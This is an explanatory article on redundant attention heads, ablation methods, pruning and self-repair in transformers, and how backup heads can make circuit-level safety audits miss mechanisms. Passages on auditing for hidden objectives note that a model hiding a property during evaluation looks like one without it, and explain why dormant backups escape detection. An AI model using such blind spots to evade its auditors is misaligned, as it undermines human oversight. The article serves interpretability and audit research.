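# Redundant and diverse attention heads, and what they mean for circuit-level safety audits

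## What does a circuit-level audit claim, and how can redundant heads mislead it?

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to pick out earlier words and copy information from them to the current word. Trained transformers seem to have more heads than necessary. Researchers can delete many of them with little effect on performance, and when they delete one that does matter, later parts of the network often compensate for some of the loss.

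Both facts cause trouble for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by how its parts work. Researchers usually look for a circuit, a set of components that together produce some behaviour. To test whether a component matters, they usually disable it and see what changes. If a second component takes over when the first is disabled, the first looks unimportant.

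Safety work has begun to rely on such experiments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists monitoring and auditing AI systems for unsafe cognition among the field's applications. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, frameworks and other governance instruments. They argue that these instruments increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and that tests of the model's outputs cannot supply it. A circuit-level audit looks for that evidence inside the model, and either identifies the components behind a behaviour or reports that no such components exist.

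### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then carries a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

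Four learned matrices make up a head. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ determine where it attends. At position $i$ the head compares its query with the key of every position $j$ up to $i$, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, and $d_h$ is the dimension of the head. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what the head copies from the places it attends to. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the head's output at position $i$ is

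$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately and likewise adds its output to the stream.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the unembedding is linear, the logit of a token such as "Mary" is the sum of contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. A component's direct effect is its own contribution to the answer's logit.

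LayerNorm complicates this sum. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, in most models before each block and again before the unembedding. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so the contributions add up exactly only if we hold the divisor fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes it at its value in the undisturbed run.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

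The best-studied circuit in a language model belongs to GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

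A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found heads that match these steps.

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token. They attend to the second "John" and pass this information into the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John".
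- Name-mover heads also act at the last token. They attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

As evidence for the name movers, Wang and colleagues found that these heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. They also ran the names in the prompts through each name mover's value and output matrices, and the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The account also has some predictive use. The model relies on spotting the repeated name, and when Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%.

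The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, some of which clearly overlap in function. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both detect the repeated name, but induction heads do so by a different route, working with previous-token heads. Backup name-mover heads are a less obvious overlap, since they copy the name strongly only when the regular name movers are disabled.

### Disabling a component

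Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and letting the rest of the network run as usual. The three common methods are zero ablation, which substitutes a vector of zeros; mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts; and resample ablation, which substitutes its output on one other prompt.

The choice of ablation method can change which components count as part of a circuit. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output as a sort of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and used mean ablation instead. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name belongs in this place but erases which name it is. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*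 that zero ablation is therefore right for a circuit that includes the mechanism for producing a name at all, and mean ablation for a circuit that only picks between names. They also show the effect of the method in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one connection carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information and resample ablation leaves it intact, so the connection belongs to the "true" circuit only under zero ablation.

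A component's total effect is the whole change in the output after ablating it, including whatever later components do differently because their input has changed. A useful head's total effect is often smaller than its direct effect, which is why much of the literature on self-repair exists. McGrath and colleagues started from the expectation that the total effect would be at least as large, since ablating a head removes its own contribution and may also break whatever depended on it.

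### Testing a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. $F(M)$ is the model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ is the same quantity when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it alone performs as the whole model does, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. That figure depends on the method used to measure it. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit with other defensible choices (ablating connections instead of whole heads, resampling instead of averaging, treating all token positions alike), the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

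A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, yet omits the other. Their second test, completeness, therefore checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small differences. But a greedy search, which added one node at a time to make the difference as large as possible, reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails this hardest version of the test.

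Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ in addition to $K$ has a large effect, measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$. All parts of the IOI circuit passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

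### Two heads that hide each other

A made-up case with two heads shows how these measures can give different results. Head A adds 2.0 to the answer's logit. Head B is in a later layer and reads the stream that A writes to. It adds nothing while A is present, but adds 1.8 when A is removed.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Cost to the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | – | 1.8 | 0.2 |
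| B | 2.0 | – | 0 |
| A and B | – | – | 2.0 |

An auditor who removes one head at a time and sets aside any head whose removal causes a drop of less than 0.5 will set aside both heads, even though together they account for the entire 2.0.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For head A, that is −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use an interaction term, which is the drop in the logit from removing both heads minus the drops from removing each alone. That is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0, which is also 1.8. Experiments on a single head can't measure this interaction because it is defined only for the pair.

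Measuring direct effects would have caught A, whose direct effect is 2.0, but missed B. An auditor who looks only at what each head adds to the answer's logit will also miss most of what S-inhibition heads do, because they work by changing where the name movers attend.

In the toy case, the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but {B} is also 90% faithful, because the test ablates everything outside the circuit, including A, and this switches B on. B therefore scores slightly higher than the published IOI circuit, even though it contributes nothing in the intact model. Both circuits fail the completeness test. Removing A from {A} leaves nothing, while the full model without A still has 1.8. Only {A, B} passes, and B meets the minimality test there only if the tester thinks of removing A first.

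Automated searches have the same problem. ACDC, an early and widely used algorithm for finding circuits, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the result by less than a set threshold. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, object that this fails to capture how connections interact. In the toy case, such a search reaches B first, deletes it because removing it doesn't change the result, and then keeps A. Run in the opposite order with a threshold of 0.5, it would delete A and keep B. Either way, it returns only one head and doesn't indicate that the other exists.

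"Redundant" can mean several things here, and a head can be redundant in one sense but not another. A head is dispensable if removing it barely hurts performance, which is true of B and nearly true of A. It is substitutable if another head takes over when it is removed, as happens only with A. Two heads are similar if, for instance, they attend to the same tokens, and the toy case doesn't specify whether A and B are similar.

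### Three claims an audit can make

An audit report might state that certain components produce a behaviour, that no component does some worrying thing X, or that removing certain components removes the behaviour. Redundancy affects these claims very differently, although they sound similar.

The sturdiest claim is that certain components produce the behaviour. An auditor tests it by ablating everything else and checking that performance holds up. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats "a small set of components carries the answer" as an existential claim, for which a single good example is enough. It certifies 220 of the 223 circuit claims it audits, in seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Redundancy does not make such a claim false, and if anything makes it easier to establish, because more sets of components would suffice.

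When heads are redundant, the circuit an audit finds may not be the only one that explains the behavior. Wang and colleagues built a cruder version of their IOI circuit without the backup name movers or the negative name movers, which push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so nobody could have told from faithfulness alone that heads were missing. Leaving out a backup head is defensible if it adds nothing in the intact model and the circuit is meant to explain only that model.

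That defence is fair as long as the model and its inputs stay as they were during the audit. But an overseer who watches only A would miss the behaviour if A failed on some unusual prompt and B produced it instead.

The claim that removing certain components removes the behaviour is true only if the components the audit did not name cannot produce the behaviour on their own. This is the completeness test with $K$ set to the whole circuit. Redundancy can make the claim false. In the toy model, 90% of the answer remains after A is removed. However, the claim is easy to check, at least on given prompts, by removing the components and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

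Further training is harder to guard against. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced attention heads in a very small model with short symbolic programs, then trained the model to recover. The model recovered almost perfectly by bypassing the programs. When Somani changed the training so that the model had to rely on the replaced heads, the mechanism moved into another head downstream, and isolating it took another round of replacement.

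Not every behaviour has a backup circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the circuit they had found for animacy (whether a thing is alive) from four models and searched the remainder for a second one. They found almost nothing, though they add that they could have missed a backup spread over many connections. Their search also started from a run on the full model, so it was poorly suited to finding a component that stays inactive until the first circuit is removed.

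Redundant heads most weaken claims that a model lacks a mechanism, which are the claims safety cases most need. Seth and Sankarapu observe that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as one that never had it. They conclude that auditors need internal evidence, though they do not think interpretability is mature enough to provide it alone. Gong and colleagues prove that internal evidence can have the same problem. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect, so no score computed from these can distinguish them. This is a worst case. Some of the IOI backups had a slight effect even before the name movers were removed, and a careful auditor might have noticed them. Still, testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and finding nothing does not prove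 that the mechanism is absent.

Scanning sets of heads helps up to a point. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples, and current models are far larger. He et al. scanned all the pairs and found that none carries the IOI answer by itself. But they searched for heads that carry the answer in the intact model, and B does not carry it there. Somani is more cautious and states the limits as part of the claim. The verified circuit holds for 1,280 listed prompts, and each connection is necessary relative to the circuit that was kept. The paper expressly does not claim that the original model lacks redundant mechanisms.

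## How many attention heads can a model lose?

Researchers have removed from about an eighth to more than nine tenths of the heads they tested and reported little loss. The figures vary widely mainly because some teams retrain the model after removing heads and others don't, and because each team chooses its own measure of loss.

Nearly all of these experiments test whether heads are dispensable. Researchers ablate some heads and compare the model's performance before and after, so the result holds only for that performance measure, that test data and the remaining heads. They can test similarity without ablation, by comparing where two heads attend, what they output or what weights they have. Substitutability takes the most work to test, because researchers have to remove heads in combination to measure the interaction term from the toy case.

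Even when two heads write nearly the same thing, the model may need both because it uses their sum. A head that writes almost nothing can be removed, even if no other head resembles it or could replace it.

### Removing heads without retraining

Much of the later literature goes back to two papers from 2019. In one, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is normally 1, and removed a head by setting its mask to 0. They tried this on BERT, a text-understanding model with 144 heads, and on a model that translates English into French. The translation model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the French one. It uses attention within the encoder, within the decoder and from the decoder to the encoder, with six layers of 16 heads for each kind.

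Removing just one of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of them, and 4 of those 8 removals improved the translations. The full model scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the most harmful single removal lowered the score by 0.53.

These effects cannot be added together. The 96 changes that Michel and colleagues list sum to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, so if heads acted independently, deleting all attention within the encoder would improve the model. But when they pruned that attention to a fifth of its heads, the BLEU score fell to around 30.

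To prune many heads at once, they ranked them by an importance score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's loss on example $x$, so the score estimates how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the mask. Computing it for every head takes only one forward and one backward pass per example. But a derivative only measures the effect of small changes to the current model, so the score can be low for a head that would matter only after another is removed.

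Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered, but beyond that it dropped sharply. They also reduced one layer at a time to its best head. Performance held up for most layers, but doing this to the translation model's last layer of attention from decoder to encoder lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third.

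### Removing heads and retraining

The other 2019 paper reports far more drastic pruning. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, took a trained translation model with 48 encoder heads, gave each head a gate $g_i$ that scales its output, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{h} \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

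The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. During training each gate takes random values, which makes the penalty differentiable, but nearly all gates end up fully open or fully closed.

On a standard English–Russian dataset, 10 of the 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

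The heads that were pruned last tended to have recognisable roles. Positional heads give their largest attention weight to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads link related words, such as a verb and its object, more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common distance between them. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. A model pruned to 17 heads still had heads in all of these roles.

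With fewer heads than that, Voita and colleagues saw positional heads begin to track syntax as well. They had frozen the decoder to stop functions from migrating there, but the encoder could still reorganise. The 10 surviving heads were therefore enough for the task once the model had adapted, but the original model may have used others too, or used those 10 differently.

Later summaries often blur this difference. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, cite both 2019 papers for the claim that a majority of heads can be removed without catastrophic loss. This is a fair description of Voita and colleagues' retrained model, but Michel and colleagues, who didn't retrain, found that the majority of heads must stay to avoid a catastrophic drop. Kadem and Zheng also report that Voita and colleagues found positional heads to be among the least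 important, when in fact they found them to be among the most important.

### Pruning current language models

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so removing a "head" can mean removing a whole group. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a key-value head together with all the query heads that depend on it, and picks the group whose removal gives the lowest perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text).

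Without retraining, the share of heads that current models can lose looks modest. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, studied 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. They scored heads in 12 ways, zeroed those that looked inactive, and re-ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, so the result does not identify a fixed set of heads that a developer could delete.

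Earlier work identified inactive heads by looking for those that put most of their attention on the first token. Such a token is called an attention sink because it draws a lot of attention, although there is often little to copy from it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that this test misses more than 7% of inactive heads on average. A head can appear to attend to meaningful words and still write almost nothing. For most models, a better sign of inactivity was a small output compared with the other heads in the layer.

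*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) prunes heads only in the higher layers and rescales what remains, which works significantly better than pruning alone. Some of the damage from pruning may therefore come from a change in scale rather than the loss of what the heads computed. There is also a limit to how much attention a model can lose. When *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed 23 of the 34 attention layers in Gemma-3-4B and kept every MLP, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell almost to chance.

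### Heads that matter for something else

Performance on one benchmark can hide a large change elsewhere. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) kept GPT-2-XL's weights fixed and trained an on/off gate for each of its 1,200 heads. The training objective rewarded turning heads off but penalised any rise in loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

This pruning removed 729 heads, 61% of the total, and perplexity, the usual measure, improved from 10.08 to 9.16 on separate WikiText text. But the pruned model could recite only 473 of the 5,540 known training passages that the original model could recite, a fall of 91.5%. Reciting a passage meant producing its next 32 tokens word for word when given the first 32.

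Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across many heads, which fits two further results. Removing 729 heads at random cut recitation even more than removing the original 729, to 330 passages, but it also raised perplexity to 147, and a model that can barely predict text will not recite much. Pruning guided by LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed a different set of 558 heads, and recitation still fell to 1,133 passages. The drop in recitation after removing the original 729 heads therefore doesn't show that the model stores its memories there.

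Part of the improvement on WikiText may come from fitting the model to Wikipedia, because the paper reports each pruned model's language-modelling performance only on the benchmark that guided its pruning. The paper also warns that other ways of prompting or sampling might still recover the training data.

Even so, an auditor who used WikiText perplexity to choose which heads to study would, in this experiment, have set aside 729 heads whose removal nearly stops the model from reciting its training data. Michel and colleagues had found that the heads that mattered most on one test set tended to matter on a second. That is some reassurance, but both sets tested the same task, and a safety audit usually looks for behaviour that standard benchmarks do not measure.

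### Comparing heads directly

The evidence suggests that most heads in a layer are not copies of each other, so duplication does not easily explain why a model can spare some of them. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Similarity between heads in the same layer varied widely, and most layers had at least one pair close to 0. *HydraHead* also converted each head's output into scores for the words in the vocabulary. In the middle and late layers, many different words scored highly across a layer's 16 heads.

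This rules out a layer of 16 copies of the same head, though a layer might still contain a few near-duplicates. Redundancy also depends on the inputs, because two heads can produce similar outputs on one set of prompts and different outputs on another.

Comparing weights avoids that problem. A head's output matrix can write only to certain directions in the residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices read only from certain directions. In GPT-2 small, each of these sets of directions is a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional stream. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how far two such subspaces $S$ and $S'$ overlap:

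$$\mathrm{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are $m$ angles. The right-hand side gives the same number directly from the matrices $U$ and $U'$, so there is no need to search for the angles. The columns of each matrix are perpendicular unit vectors that span one of the subspaces.

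The kernel ranges from 0 to $m$ and roughly counts the dimensions two subspaces share. If they have ten directions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals 10. For two random subspaces, it averages $d_{\text{head}}^2 / d_{\text{model}}$. In GPT-2 small that is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, while identical subspaces would score 64.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether heads with the same role in the IOI circuit overlap more than others. They do, but not enough to identify a head's role. When pairs were ranked by overlap, a pair with the same role ranked above a pair with different roles about 81% of the time. But same-role pairs are rare (15 of the 10,296 pairs are induction heads, for example), so most of the pairs near the top of the ranking did not share a role.

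They found that the directions an S-inhibition head writes to overlap strongly with those that the queries of a name mover and two backup name movers read from. Judging from the weights alone, the backups seem to respond to the same signal as the heads they can replace, but only an ablation can establish that they take over when those heads fail.

The method is also harder to apply to newer models. In grouped-query attention, some heads share key and value weights, so they overlap completely on those weights by design. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

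### Why a model might need many heads

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) argues that many heads would be useful even if every word needed to attend to only one other word. A common explanation for multiple heads is that a word may need to attend to several others at once.

Adler asks how many relations between tokens one layer can store in its queries and keys. Suppose there are $m$ items with $m'$ links between them, and the layer must pick out the linked items in any context. Its budget is the total key dimension $D_K = h\,d_k$, the number of heads times the width of each. Adler proves that this budget must grow at least as fast as

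$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}$$

Storing twice as many links therefore takes almost twice the budget. But one head of width 512 uses the same budget as eight heads of width 64, so the bound is not a reason to use several heads instead of one.

Interference gives several small heads an advantage over one wide head. When there are more items than dimensions in the residual stream, the items' vectors have to overlap. A query meant for one item then also picks up traces of links stored for others. This noise grows with the number of links in the head, and smaller heads hold fewer links each. The softmax in each head also keeps noise in one head from adding directly to the signal in another. If the layer summed the raw scores instead, its heads would be equivalent to one wide head and the advantage would disappear. Adler confirmed the advantage in single-layer experiments,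 including one with a full transformer block and word vectors from GPT-2.

On this view, a model that still performs well after pruning has more capacity than it heavily uses. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds something similar in a simplified mathematical model, where training leaves about one necessary head per hidden feature and the rest can be removed. The memorisation results are less reassuring because they suggest that, in large models, heads that are unused on one benchmark may store relations the model needs for other tasks.

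Some spare heads may also be left over from training. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that all heads were about equally important after one or two passes through the data, and that a clear group of unimportant heads had formed by the tenth. Voita and colleagues cut a model from 144 heads, counted across all attention types, to 58 and scored 29.36 BLEU, against 29.6 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same 58 heads reached only 28.95. The extra heads seem to have helped the model learn, even though removing them later had little effect.

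### From a pruned model to a circuit

If a model still performs a task well after pruning, without retraining, the remaining heads are sufficient for that task. This supports the most reliable kind of audit claim, that certain components can produce a behaviour. It doesn't show that the full model relies on those heads, or that no other set would work as well.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) show how many other sets of heads there may be. They fitted a gate between 0 and 1 to every head in four Llama 3 models of one to eight billion parameters, without changing the weights. They did this twice, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays open both times, interferes with it if the gate stays closed both times, and is irrelevant if the gate follows the pressure.

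By this test, about 63% of heads were irrelevant to a syntax task and 65% to commonsense questions, but only 39% to mathematics. The labels were not stable when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten random seeds. In the three-billion-parameter base model, 68% of heads facilitated the syntax task in at least one run, but only 1.5% did so in all ten. Results for mathematics were steadier, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating the task in every run, depending on the model.

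Some of this variation may be noise in the fitting. But interchangeable heads would produce the same pattern, because when either of two heads is enough, the procedure can keep either one. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sub-circuits with little overlap. An auditor who ran the procedure once would find a working circuit and could easily mistake it for the only one.

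Importance scores can also make a circuit look too small. Tan and colleagues rated 29 of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B as critical for finding a planted fact in a long text, and 407 as replaceable. They then rebuilt the model with ordinary attention in only some heads and a form that needs less computation in the rest, and retrained it. The model scored 38% on a harder version of the task with ordinary attention in the top 25% of heads, and 19% with it in the top 10%, which is still more heads than they had rated critical. They suggest that the scores may be incomplete or that the new design may not work well with so little ordinary attention. They also note that tests on single heads underrate any head that has a backup.

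Pruning is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent, because a head that looks dispensable may be a backup or may matter for a behaviour that nobody measured. An auditor can safely ignore such heads only if the developer deploys the model without them.

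## What happens when a head that matters is removed?

Research on self-repair began when Wang and colleagues removed heads that seemed to do a lot, whereas pruning studies mostly remove heads that seem to do little. In GPT-2 small, they had identified three name movers, which copy the remaining name to the output in the IOI task. Most classes of heads in the circuit had several members, so they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any others. To their surprise, the model could still do the task, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%.

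### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues remeasured every head's direct effect with the name movers still ablated. Several heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors to the right answer. They set a cutoff at 2% of the logit difference, excluded heads already in another class, and called the remaining eight backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

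Some of the recovery came from the two negative name movers, heads that normally make the right answer less likely. Removing the name movers weakened this effect in both heads and reversed it in one.

The eight backups behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four attend and copy much as name movers do, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. An auditor who searched for heads similar to the name movers would probably find only about half of the backups that Wang and colleagues list. Two of the eight are in the same layer as the earliest name movers, so their output can't change when the name movers are removed.

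The label "backup" describes what these heads do on only one task, IOI. Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on more varied text and found cases where the backup heads moved names in the intact model. A head that looks inactive on IOI prompts may therefore be active on other text.

The 5% figure depends somewhat on the set-up. When Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment, the logit difference started at 2.57 and fell by 0.28, or about 11%. They also found that ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so testing one head at a time understates what these heads do as a group.

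### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues did not know whether the effect existed outside their task. McGrath and colleagues found it in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

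They worked with whole layers instead of single heads. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then measured its total effect by resample ablation, using outputs from 15 other prompts. Contrary to their expectation, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were only weakly related except in the late layers.

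To see where the difference went, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every layer, ablated one attention layer $m$, and recorded the direct effects again. They then added up the changes in everything downstream:

$$\mathrm{CE}_m = \sum_{l > m} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{attn}_l) + \sum_{l \ge m} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{MLP}_l)$$

CE is the compensatory effect and DE is the direct effect. The second sum starts at layer $m$ itself because each MLP comes after the attention in its layer.

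In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. Across all the prompts, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network.

At layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the downstream changes, so the size of the response there was predictable from one prompt to the next. This does not mean that the model recovered 92% of what it had lost.

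Early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, but ablating them did a lot of damage because later layers depend on their output. For a component that works through others, comparing direct and total effects is therefore a poor test of whether anything replaces it. Because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, they also could not identify which heads the model had lost or which had compensated.

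### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time from models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They tested the models on ordinary text instead of chosen prompts, using up to a million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. As in the toy case, they measured self-repair as the change in the logit (here that of the correct next token) minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to this logit. After resample ablation it will usually add about nothing, so its direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means later parts of the network have compensated for 60% of the loss.

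The measure can also be negative for a helpful head. This happens when later components perform worse without the head, so the logit falls by more than the head had added. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model family they tested. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer follows and only the final normalisation can change.

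Individual cases vary widely around these averages. When the same head in Pythia-410M was removed, later components made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others. When they overcompensate, removing a head that supports the correct token raises that token's logit. For a few heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda suggest this may be because repair is nearly complete for some heads.

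They do not give a single percentage for all heads, because dividing self-repair by a direct effect close to zero produces extreme values, and a simple rule such as "70% repair in all late layers" does not fit their data. So the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found is best read as a result about certain layers of one model on factual prompts.

Some of the variation may come from the ablation itself. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct logit even when the head had been helping. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue more generally that standard ablation methods remove a different amount of signal on each prompt, and that the experimenter doesn't control how much. If so, two studies can report different amounts of repair for the same component because they removed different amounts of its signal.

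Some heads seem to have no substitute. Rushing and Nanda report that later components do not seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads or the previous-token heads they rely on. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If nothing compensates for these heads, ablation would fairly measure their importance, which would help auditors. But Rushing and Nanda call the evidence anecdotal and give no figures. Their measure is also poorly suited to previous-token heads, because much of these heads' effect on the answer comes through other heads rather than from adding directly to the answer's logit.

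### Larger and newer models

The clearest evidence on model size comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name on IOI prompts to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured how far the logit difference between the two names fell on 2,000 new prompts.

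| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share made good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

In the three smallest models, removing some of the heads that retrieve the right name slightly increased that name's lead over the wrong one. In the two largest models, about two thirds of the damage from removing heads reached the output.

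Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend when they damaged the heads by quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. It also rose overall in OPT, a second model family.

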